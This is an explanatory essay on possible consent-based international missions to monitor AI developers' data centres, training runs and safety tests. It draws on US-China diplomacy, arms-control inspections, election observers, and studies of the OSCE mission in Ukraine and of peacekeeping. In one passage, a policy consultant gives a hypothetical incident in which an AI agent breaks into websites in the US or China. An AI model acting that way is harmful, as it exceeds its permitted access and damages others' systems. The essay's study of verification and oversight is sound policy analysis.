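# International AI monitoring missions that depend on the consent of the monitored party

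## What is a consent-based AI monitoring mission, and does one exist?

An international AI monitoring mission is a team that governments jointly send to a developer of advanced AI, and into its data centres, to check whether the developer and its government are keeping their commitments. The monitors look at sites and records, ask questions and write reports, but they cannot give orders or impose penalties. In a consent-based mission, the host government and the developer have both agreed to let the monitors in, both keep control of their own systems, and either can ask the monitors to leave. Governments have for decades sent unarmed observers to watch ceasefires and troop withdrawals on similar terms. Nobody had set up such a mission for AI as of early December 2026.

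Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in a letter of 30 November that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If several states respond to warnings like this by promising limits on AI, each will want to know whether the others are keeping to them. A state can check with its own satellites and spies, or through a monitoring mission with people on site.

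### The parts of a mission

Suppose two states, A and B, promise each other that no developer on their territory will start training a model above a certain size until its previous model has passed an agreed set of safety tests. Neither state is willing to rely on the other's promise alone, so they agree on a joint mission to check compliance. The sending parties are the governments that set up and staff the mission, in this case A and B, perhaps with a third state that both trust. While the team works in A, A is the host state, because its law governs the building, the visas and the police outside. The developer is the company or state body that trains and runs the models. The monitored party may be A or the developer, and the difference matters because A has made a promise about everyone on its territory, while the developer can answer only for its own training.

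The arrangement depends on two texts, a mandate and a status agreement. In the mandate, the parties specify what the mission may check, by what means and for how long. In the status agreement, they settle the monitors' legal position in the host state: whether the police may arrest them, whether customs officers may open their laptops, and how freely they may travel between sites. Without a status agreement, even monitors with a broad mandate could face prosecution, because most states have criminal laws that cover foreigners asking companies for their secrets.

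Governments or public institutes may lend monitors to the mission, or the mission may employ them directly. The monitors produce little besides reports. A mission that finds a breach cannot stop it, so its effect depends entirely on who receives the report, whether they believe it and what they then do.

People often propose missions alongside several other arrangements that resemble them. One is a regulator, which acts under domestic law and can compel developers to comply. Dario Amodei, head of the US developer Anthropic, argued in June for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, modelled on the US aviation regulator, according to TechCentral, in *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. He returned to the subject on 30 November, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list among his suggestions that the government have authority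 to block training as well as releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body. Developers would at first send it their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release; later, passing its tests would become a condition of selling in the US market. TechCentral observed that Hassabis did not explain how a body based in the United States would get Chinese developers to submit anything. A mission would have far less power than either body, but it could work in both the United States and China.

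A hired auditor needs only the developer's agreement. The developer chooses and pays the auditor and negotiates the scope of the audit, and no foreign government takes part. Foreign governments also have no role in two other arrangements: the embedding of outside evaluators among a developer's staff, which some developers have agreed to, and the self-policing that US firms promised in a voluntary White House accord in September.

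Treaty inspectorates are the closest equivalent to consent-based missions, but they differ in what can happen after a state refuses access. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, also enters under agreements that those states have signed. If a state refuses, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. A consent-based mission has no such body behind it. If the host state refuses access, the mission reports the refusal, and the other parties decide for themselves what to do.

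### Whose consent, and in what form

A mission needs consent from both the host state and the developer. Foreign officials have no right to carry out official work on another state's territory without its permission. They also need the developer's agreement because it holds the passwords and logs and employs the engineers who can explain what the logs mean.

Either the government or the developer can obstruct a mission that the other has welcomed. A government may promise access to every large data centre in the country, but where private firms own the data centres, monitors cannot enter until the firms agree or the legislature obliges them to. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in the United States eleven weeks after Amodei called for oversight in an essay of 12 September, so for now an American developer's consent to foreign monitors would be voluntary. Conversely,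 a firm may invite foreign evaluators, but its government may refuse them visas or treat showing them the inside of a model as an illegal export. Where the developer is a state body, the government's consent is also the developer's, at least formally.

Some host states could probably order their developers to cooperate with a monitoring mission. TechCentral took the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in mid-2026 as evidence that the US government can switch off the most powerful models overnight, and a government with that power could presumably also require developers to admit monitors. But an unwilling developer can follow the exact terms of such an order and still show the monitors very little, so its cooperation matters in practice even where the law does not require its consent.

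Consent can also be standing or case-by-case. A party that gives standing consent agrees in advance to a defined set of later visits or requests, such as visits to any declared data centre (one the party has listed as open to monitoring) at two days' notice for three years. Under case-by-case consent, the monitors must ask each time, and the party may refuse. Standing consent is much more valuable to the sending parties, because a party that gives it and then turns the monitors away has visibly broken a commitment. A party that decides case by case can refuse without breaking a commitment, or delay its agreement until it has hidden what it doesn't want the monitors to see.

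Consent is withdrawable when the party that gave it may end the whole arrangement. Both standing and case-by-case consent can be withdrawable, and in a mission of this kind consent ultimately always is, because nobody can make the host state keep the monitors. The parties can still agree on how withdrawal happens. For example, they can require three months' notice with written reasons, which gives the other side time to react that a phone call ordering the team out within days would not.

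The mission needs consent from both the host state and the developer, so the more restrictive consent determines its access. If the host state grants standing access for three years but the developer insists on approving every request, the monitors have only case-by-case access.

### What there is to monitor

The most physical things a mission could check are the specialised chips that advanced AI depends on and the data centres where developers install them by the thousand. Monitors can count chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide. A mission could also check training runs, the long computations, often lasting weeks or months, in which a model learns from data. These leave traces in power use and in the machines' records. A training run produces a set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a mission might check how well the developer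 guards them or whether it has moved them. It might also check how the developer uses a model internally, before release or without releasing it at all, and whether the developer ran safety tests, on which version of the model, and with what result. Monitors can see a data centre for themselves, but they would depend almost wholly on the developer's own records to check internal use and safety tests.

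Recent promises and proposals show why the list should include the less visible items. VandeHei and Allen report that one of Amodei's suggestions of 30 November was to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Nobody could check compliance by watching which products go on sale, because the rule covers internal use. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed starting to train its next model by six weeks. A monitor with access to the company's computing records could confirm a statement like that in an afternoon if the records were complete.

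### The position in December 2026

The closest the two leading AI powers, the US and China, have come to agreeing on a mission is a plan for a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The two governments announced the plan on 26 September after a three-day summit in Washington, according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Seven weeks later, just before the two presidents met again in November, the US government's international broadcaster VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operational and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

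Some of the delay is understandable. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He gave the example of a likely trigger in which an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, breaks into websites in either country.

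Even if the channel worked fully, each government would share only what it chose to, and nobody would inspect the other side. The channel could still help prepare for a mission, which would need the same technical staff and the same agreement on what counts as serious. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was less hopeful. He suggested that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

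Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share ways of testing advanced systems. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he told CNBC afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. According to the Xinhua account in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi emphasized closer communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

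The military agreement is a promise about conduct that is hard to check, because a weapon with a human in charge can look exactly like one without from the outside. The Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on civilian AI, but The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, found no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the incident channel came any closer to working. The meeting also didn't settle the dispute over chips. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. Chinese monitors in an American data centre would be close to the hardware that those rules are meant to keep out of Chinese hands.

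Beyond the two powers, the argument is about whether to build an international institution at all. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" ("superintelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (Anews, 2026) also quotes him as warning that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that at the same meeting Amodei asked for stronger verification systems, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation. Fu's statement was more favourable to international oversight than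 Kratsios's, but calling for cooperation is a much smaller commitment than opening a data centre to inspectors.

The American position all but rules out a mission under a new UN agency during this administration, but it does not clearly rule out one that two states arrange between themselves and either can end. Kratsios objected to global structures and outside control, and in the same week his government agreed to the bilateral channel with China. Still, people in Washington who oppose foreign monitors in US data centres could easily describe even a bilateral mission as a step toward the outside control he rejected.

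Two days before that Security Council meeting, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement with a very different aim. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatures at launch, from the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states and the president of the European Commission. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

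An institution could meet this last request by publishing methods or training evaluators, without ever sending anyone to inspect a developer, because the wording asks only that it enable verification. The signatories also ask UN members only to explore the idea. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because a mission needs the consent of the states where the leading developers work, even if twenty others support it.

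On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the British presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. One of its four principles, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. Burnham has left open who those experts would be and whether they could check developers in other countries. He hopes for agreement at the leaders' summit in November 2027, but conceded that the world could not wait that long to act.

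Before then the G20 meets under American chairmanship, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards ahead of the meeting. The US will receive them coolly. Since September it has been pressing the other members to create no new institutions for governing AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). The G20 could not impose a mission on anyone in any case. Trump and Xi should also meet there, for the fourth time this year, and their conversation is more likely than the communiqué to bring monitoring nearer. Even between the two of them, the obvious next step is only to get September's warning channel working.

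## Why would a government or a developer agree to be monitored?

A monitoring mission, unlike a warning channel, would put foreign officials next to a developer's chips and logs. A government or developer will therefore probably accept one only if it expects to gain more than it gives up. States have faced this choice with warships, nuclear tests, missiles and elections, and their reasons are fairly well documented.

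### What the monitored party gains

The main attraction for a government is that others accept limits too. If American officials fear that a Chinese developer will secretly train a dangerous model, and Chinese officials fear the same of an American developer, each government may open its own data centres in exchange for access to the other's. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, describes the benefit as greater confidence that others are upholding shared commitments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a much bigger bargain, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training.

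*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement in which each side would declare its largest training runs in advance and let monitors check the declarations, but neither would have to stop training. Each would get warning of what the other was doing. Daley concedes that a country expecting its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join, because warning mostly helps whoever is behind.

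Developers may want restraint from one another as well. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* in the newsletter Amodo. A developer that wants to go slower but expects its rivals to overtake it has good reason to accept monitoring if its rivals are monitored too.

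Monitoring might also help a developer keep its customers abroad. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that offers many firms' models. The US government is moving towards blocking Chinese models on security grounds, and the Chinese government has begun telling its own users to remove some American ones. MacCarthy proposes common safety tests to keep both markets open, and a firm facing a ban might accept monitors for the same reason. But this argument supports tests of a finished model better than visits to a data centre, because customers care much more about whether a model is safe to use than about how many chips it took to train.

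A developer might also consent in the hope of avoiding stricter regulation. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government encourages developers to hand over their most capable models for up to 30 days of classified testing before release. The scheme is voluntary, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that some people in the industry already see it as the beginning of a licensing regime. A developer that fears licensing could accept monitors to show that compulsion is unnecessary. It could equally refuse them, fearing that a working inspection system would make compulsion easier to introduce.

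### Why governments that cheat still invite observers

A government or developer may also agree to be monitored because outsiders may assume that whoever refuses has something to hide. *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde, 2011) traces how refusing election observers came to look suspicious. When the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista tried to invite foreign observers in 1958, the United Nations and the Organization of American States both declined to send any. By 2006, observers were present at more than 80% of the world's elections. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia both invited them, and many leaders like them still went to great lengths to rig the vote.

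According to Hyde, foreign governments and lenders increasingly rewarded countries that were becoming democratic with money and standing, but they couldn't easily tell which rulers were sincere. Sincere rulers invited observers as a signal, since they had little to fear from observers at an honest election. As the practice spread, outsiders came to believe that every sincere democrat invited observers, so refusing them began to suggest that a ruler planned to cheat. After Iran held its 2009 election without observers, President Obama cited their absence as a reason nobody could be certain what had happened at the polls. Rulers planning fraud could refuse observers and face near-certain suspicion, or invite them and hope they would miss or excuse the fraud. Most invited them, although critical reports have preceded sanctions, aid cuts and even uprisings.

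If the same thing happened with AI, a developer's invitation would prove little, because a developer that meant to cheat would have the same reason to issue one. What the monitors could see would matter far more. For now, developers are under almost no pressure to invite monitors, since nobody expects them to admit an international mission. The pressure might also never reach the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Hyde found that established democracies were long exempt from the expectation, and that the rulers who felt it were seeking benefits from abroad. The United States and China grant such benefits more often than they seek them. A smaller state that wants access to chips, or a developer that wants foreign customers, would be easier to pressure.

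### What the monitored party risks

To check whether a training run stayed under an agreed limit, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the computation itself. Daley points out that they could learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities work for the military or the intelligence services. They could also learn how a developer organises its most valuable process. Even a series of bare summaries could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival can store the summaries and reanalyse them later with better tools.

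Honest monitors might learn secrets just by doing their job, and a dishonest one could recruit an engineer or copy a file. Monitoring can also disrupt work. Visits take up engineers' time, and a rule that monitors must approve a site before training begins could delay a developer by weeks in a race where days matter. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nuclear negotiators worried about disruption, cost, industrial competitiveness and sovereignty as well as secrets. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large-scale AI computing would be similar to, or lower than, what states already accept for nuclear inspections. Expense alone is therefore unlikely to stop a mission.

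A government or developer may also refuse monitoring because it fears being caught. It may plan to cheat or want to keep the option, or it may fear that monitors will find something embarrassing outside their mandate, such as careless security. Few officials would admit to these reasons, and they can cite "national security" or "trade secrets" instead.

### Too little access, or too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states don't avoid arms races by letting each other monitor their weapons. Arms races are expensive, and both sides would be better off agreeing not to run them. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections.

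According to one model of arms deals, inspectors see more than they were sent to check. In this model, one state might arm, and another might respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. They can instead make a deal in which the first state doesn't arm and the second rewards it. The first state decides whether to allow monitoring, which makes secret arming easier to detect but may also show the second state where the first is weak.

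A deal must meet two conditions. Monitoring must be good enough that cheating isn't worth trying, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned, which they call the security requirement. Suppose deterring cheating requires a 60% chance of detecting a breach, and the inspected state can safely allow enough access for a 75% chance. Any access that gives a chance between 60% and 75% meets both conditions. If the state can safely allow only enough access for a 45% chance, no deal is possible, however sincere both sides are.

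In the model, the two sides always reach a deal if monitoring reveals nothing else of value, even if they are bitter enemies with strong incentives to cheat. Agreement is harder when inspectors checking compliance would also see other secrets. Inspectors are unnecessary where a side's satellites and spies can already see enough. The naval powers could limit battleships between the world wars because a battleship took years to build, in plain view. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain resisted the inspections required. Its stocks had run dangerously low, and ministers did not want France to discover what one of them called the "bareness of the cupboard".

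One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which gave up its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office, because it was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But letting them in could have endangered Saddam, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, which is the inference from refusal to guilt that Hyde describes. They were wrong, and the mistake helped lead to the disastrous invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would have been avoided without this trade-off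 between inspection and security, which is harder to establish.

Inspection terms that both sides would accept can emerge over time as well as disappear. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides later settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country. The treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles followed in 1987.

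A large AI data centre is conspicuous, like a battleship, and draws a great deal of power. But like a palace, it may hold secrets, since the same chips may run a commercial product in the morning and an intelligence agency's work in the afternoon. Techniques that protect secrets could widen the range of monitoring that both sides would accept. So could a neutral monitor who reports only whether the state is complying, if both sides believe the monitor is impartial and free of spies. Better analysis of the monitors' data is less likely to help because, as Daley warns, it also extracts more secrets from the same records, and the monitored party may respond by handing over less.

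### How likely must detection be?

A simpler calculation than Coe and Vaynman's shows how likely detection must be for cheating to bring a loss on average. Say a developer would gain G by breaking a limit undetected and would lose L if monitors caught it, and the probability of detection is d. The average gain from cheating is then (1 − d)G − dL, which is negative when d is greater than G/(G + L).

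Suppose the monitored party gains G = 10 from an undetected breach and loses L = 5 if it is caught. To deter the breach, monitors need a better than 0.67 chance of detecting it. With L = 40, they need only a better than 0.2 chance. If each visit independently has a one-in-four chance of exposing the breach, the first case takes four visits and the second takes one. A mission backed by weak penalties therefore has to be more intrusive, which makes consent harder to get. This is a particular problem for consent-based missions because L consists only of what the other parties do with the report, such as ending their own restraint, plus any customers or reputation the developer loses.

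Making L enormous would not solve the problem either, because monitors make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse one compliant developer in ten, and the accusation brings the same loss as a real breach would, complying becomes less attractive and d has to rise to compensate. Coe and Vaynman also note that more false alarms make a deal harder to sustain.

The formula also assumes that a developer caught cheating loses what it gained, which might not be true with AI. If monitors discover a forbidden training run only after it has finished, the developer still has the model. The expected gain from cheating is then G − dL, so if L is no larger than G, cheating leaves the developer no worse off even when detection is certain.

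| Loss if caught (gain = 10) | Detection needed, basic case | With one false accusation in ten | If the cheat keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 0.67 | above 0.70 | no level is enough |
| 10 | above 0.50 | above 0.55 | no level is enough |
| 40 | above 0.20 | above 0.28 | above 0.25 |

These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody can measure G or L for a real developer, and the people making the decision may misjudge d badly. Penalties also do little to prevent honest mistakes. An engineer who exceeds the limit by misconfiguring a training run did not choose to break it, though monitors may still help spot the mistake. Some parties also value the commitment itself. A developer that believes larger models are dangerous may have nothing to gain from breaking a limit on them, so it would comply even without monitors. It might still invite them because its rivals cannot see its motives.

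### What the negotiators left out in 1963

In practice, governments argue about numbers of inspections and rarely about probabilities. American, British and Soviet negotiators spent nearly five years trying to ban all nuclear tests, but failed because of underground tests. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, recount that experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and agreed that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But instruments could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, and the United States wanted to inspect the doubtful cases on site.

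The Soviet Union at first demanded what amounted to a veto over these inspections. According to a chronology in Time, it offered three a year in August 1960, against an American figure of 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By early 1963 Khrushchev would again consider two or three. The United States was asking for seven, and Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered six or even five.

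The Soviet suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had hoped that inspection would open up Soviet society to "qualified observers". JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Moscow also feared inspectors would expose its vastly exaggerated claims about its nuclear arsenal. US Secretary of State Christian Herter had been willing to accept an imperfect system that would discourage cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. Three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley observes that neither number came from a seismologist.

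In the end the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspectors. They then took only 12 days to agree to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but underground testing became routine and the arms race continued. Governments could make a similar compromise over AI by limiting large data centres, which satellites can help to find, while leaving developers' internal use of their models unrestricted. Such an agreement would be worth having, but it would also give developers a reason to move risky work to where nobody was monitoring it.

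### When a government and its developer disagree

A government and a developer on its territory have different things to gain and lose from monitoring. The government gains the other state's restraint, while the developer puts up with the visits and the delay. They also have different secrets to protect. A developer may worry most about a nearby competitor learning its methods, whereas its government worries about a foreign power learning which data centres serve its intelligence agencies. Limits on access that satisfy one may therefore not satisfy the other.

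The deterrence condition also has to hold separately for the government and the developer. Suppose the government would lose 40 if monitors exposed a breach, because the other state would abandon its own limits, but the developer would lose only 5. If each stands to gain 10 from cheating, a 0.2 chance of detection would deter the government, but deterring the developer would take a 0.67 chance. The government could then promise compliance in good faith while its developer cheats, unless domestic law makes the developer bear more of the loss.

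A developer may sometimes be keener on monitoring than its government, because it wants its foreign rivals to slow down. But it may not be clear whom in the government the developer should ask for permission. Asia Society found that neither Washington nor Beijing has an institution with both the technical skill to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results.

American officials have several reasons to hesitate. Asia Society cites Chinese cyber operations against critical infrastructure, long-standing complaints about stolen intellectual property, and the distillation of American models (training new models on their answers). To someone who believes those reports, letting Chinese monitors into an American laboratory would seem to make further theft easier. Many policymakers also think any constraint on American firms helps China, and those who expect the American lead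 to last have little to gain from sharing information.

Chinese officials have comparable fears. According to MacCarthy, they worry that the United States could use advanced models to attack Chinese networks, and they have told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing flaws that they say allow American surveillance. Chinese security officials could cite the CIA's use of the Iraqi inspections as a precedent. Monitors counting chips in Chinese data centres would also learn how well American export controls were working, and might find a shortage that Beijing would rather conceal. If China believes it can catch up, it has a further reason to avoid limits that would hold it in second place.

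If Coe and Vaynman are right, monitoring would probably be riskier for China than for the United States, because a more closed state has more to reveal. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, since the Soviet Union could learn a good deal about it without inspectors. It therefore pressed for inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. American officials could make the same case today for sending monitors to China, but they would have to accept Chinese monitors in return, which is hard to reconcile with the present administration's hostility to outside oversight.

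## How have monitoring missions without powers of enforcement fared?

Governments have often sent monitors with no power to stop the fighting into war zones, though they have never sent monitors into an AI data centre. After civil wars, peace has on average lasted longer where such missions were present. But the mission in Ukraine, one of the most ambitious, ended with a full-scale invasion. In Iraq and Iran, inspectors with much stronger legal rights lost access when the governments stopped cooperating.

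### The OSCE in Ukraine, 2014 to 2022

In March 2014, three days after Russia formally annexed Crimea, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) set up its Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine. The OSCE's 57 participating states, which include Russia and Ukraine, take such decisions by consensus. Russia therefore had to agree to the mission and could later end it by refusing to renew its mandate. The first monitors arrived within a day of the decision. Towards the end, the mission had more than 1,300 members, including almost 700 monitors from 44 states. *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025) draws on nine interviews with former staff and officials to explain what went wrong.

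The OSCE states wrote the mission's mandate before war broke out between Ukraine and Russian-backed forces in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions of eastern Ukraine. They asked unarmed civilians to observe, report and encourage dialogue across the country, in the hope of preventing a conflict. After the Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015, the mission also had to monitor a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons. The mandate was loose enough to cover the new work, and the states never updated it, largely because they feared that the 57 of them would not all agree on a new text.

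As a result, neither the mandate nor the Minsk agreements defined a ceasefire violation or fixed the line between the two sides. Monitors had to check whether heavy weapons had been withdrawn without knowing exactly which areas the weapons were supposed to have left. Friedrich and Mackiewicz accept that vague wording may have been the only way to reach an agreement. But the mission's leaders never drew up the usual plan that turns a mandate into specific tasks, and some monitors struggled to explain to people near the front what they were there to do.

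The monitors were entitled to go anywhere in Ukraine, but they often met obstruction in the areas outside government control. The first Minsk agreement had provided for monitoring of the Russian-Ukrainian border, but the second left this out, and Russia kept sole control of a 400-kilometre stretch. A separate OSCE mission watched two border crossings until 2021, but its access was severely restricted even there. Satellite images showed only some of the troops and equipment crossing elsewhere. The monitors ended up concentrating on the Ukrainian side, where they could move more freely, so their findings depended partly on their access.

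The mission tried to extend its reach with drones, fixed cameras, satellite images and acoustic sensors. In 2020 and 2021 the cameras registered up to a third of all violations. But combatants, especially the Russian-backed forces, also targeted the equipment, jamming drone signals and destroying cameras. The mission increasingly struggled to analyse and store the data it collected.

Concern for the monitors' safety also limited what they could see. After a mission member died in April 2017, the states that had lent monitors became more cautious, and some recalled their people mid-patrol. Several officials proposed arming the monitors, but one former mission leader questioned whether guns would be any use against artillery.

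### What the mission in Ukraine achieved

The mission documented more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations between 2016 and 2021, or nearly 700 a day. The yearly count fell from about 400,000 in 2017 to a low of fewer than 100,000 in 2021, the last full year before Russia invaded. This suggests that the number of violations is a poor guide to what a government intends to do next.

These records gave outsiders a much clearer picture of the fighting. The monitors also negotiated local truces, known as "windows of silence", so that engineers could repair damaged infrastructure along the front and aid could get through. This required contacts on both sides, which the monitors could hardly have built without a lasting presence. Some researchers consider the mission's long stay its greatest achievement.

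The monitors in Ukraine had no mandate to determine which side was responsible for a violation, and the Minsk agreements contained no penalties. A former member of the mission said that the number of recorded violations made no difference without "political follow-up". Governments frustrated by the fighting added more monitors and argued about equipment, which made them feel they were taking action. Russia repeatedly raised individual violations, even in calls between heads of state, which took time away from the political dispute and supported its claim that Ukraine was breaking the agreements.

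Experts disagree about whether the monitors should have assigned blame. Friedrich and Mackiewicz think assigning blame could have forced some accountability on Russia, although it would probably have made the monitors' work harder and responsibility is often difficult to establish. Conciliation Resources' *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021), however, describes monitors as better at building confidence and communication than at policing violations. Both jobs are useful, but they can conflict because a commander may stop talking to monitors who have just accused him of breaking the ceasefire.

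After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia voted against extending the OSCE's monitoring mission there, and the mandate expired on 31 March. The evacuation was chaotic. Several Ukrainian staff were detained in Russian-occupied areas, although Russia was among the states that had approved the mission.

Friedrich and Mackiewicz conclude that the mission inadvertently stabilised a violent status quo and gave governments the impression that they were dealing with the conflict. They think a new mission would be useful only if violations had serious military or economic consequences. They also urge negotiators to decide in advance what terms would be worse than no agreement, and to walk away if they cannot get anything better.

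In *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, Charap, Haberman and colleagues are more favourable to monitoring, although they find many of the same faults. They blame the ambiguous text, the lack of penalties and the failure to address why Russia had intervened. They add that the parties had no procedure for renegotiating when they missed deadlines, so they continued the process without real commitment. They propose, among other remedies, a larger monitoring effort with much better sensors. Verjee and Sticher likewise argued in April 2025 that a new mission could strengthen a ceasefire if the parties learned from the old one, according to the summary on The Loop's *Articles by Valerie Sticher*.

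The more favourable view seems fairer to the monitors, who largely carried out their mandate. But the case for repeating the mission on the same terms is weak, since governments had years of evidence and did little with it. Nobody can know how the war would have gone without the mission, so evidence from Ukraine alone cannot establish whether monitoring helps.

### Does peace last longer where monitors are present?

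Political scientists have tried to answer this question by comparing many conflicts. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna, 2004) covers 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars since the Second World War. Some lasted less than two months and others lasted decades. International personnel were present after 41 of the wars. Fortna followed each peace until the same parties resumed fighting or until the end of 1999.

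At first sight, peacekeepers made almost no difference. War resumed in 42% of cases without them and 39% of cases with them. For UN missions alone, peace failed slightly more often with peacekeepers than without them.

A simple comparison like this is misleading because governments don't send peacekeepers at random. Missions will look more successful than they are if they go mostly to easy cases, and less successful if they go mostly to hard ones. Fortna therefore examined where missions went before asking what they achieved.

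Peacekeepers mostly went where peace was less likely to last. Peace is generally most stable after one side has won outright, and peacekeepers went to only 11% of those cases, compared with over 60% of the wars that ended in a treaty and over 78% of those that ended in an informal truce. Among the wars since 1989 with no clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of 16 without UN peacekeepers and in 8 of 23 with them.

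Fortna then used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates the risk of war resuming at a given time if peace has held until then. The model compares cases with and without peacekeepers while adjusting for how the war ended, how long it lasted, how many people it killed, how many factions fought in it and whether it was ethnic or religious. It also adjusts for the country's economic development, dependence on natural resources, earlier level of democracy and army size.

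After 1989, the estimated risk of another war was almost 70% lower while peacekeepers were present. A successful mission should also produce peace that lasts after they leave, and when Fortna included those later years, the estimated reduction was 84%.

She also compared four types of mission. Observer missions are small and unarmed, and are the closest to the AI missions people now propose. Traditional peacekeepers carry light weapons, usually for self-defence only, and multidimensional missions add civilian work such as running elections or training police. All three depend on the belligerents' consent. Enforcement missions have larger, better armed forces and can impose peace without it.

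| Mission after civil wars, 1989–1999 | Cases | War resumed | Estimated change in risk while present | Estimated change, including the years after departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 9 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Observer | 7 | 1 | −81% | −94% |
| Traditional | 8 | 3 | −86% | −83% |
| Multidimensional | 7 | 2 | −53% | −84% |
| Enforcement | 12 | 5 | −43% | −73% |

Observer missions look very effective in these figures, but there were only seven, and one more failure of peace would have doubled their raw failure rate. While missions were present, the four types together were clearly associated with longer peace, but only the estimate for traditional peacekeeping was statistically significant by itself. Over the whole period since the Second World War, observer missions were associated with a statistically significant 80% lower risk of peace failing, while enforcement missions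 were associated with a higher risk that could have been due to chance.

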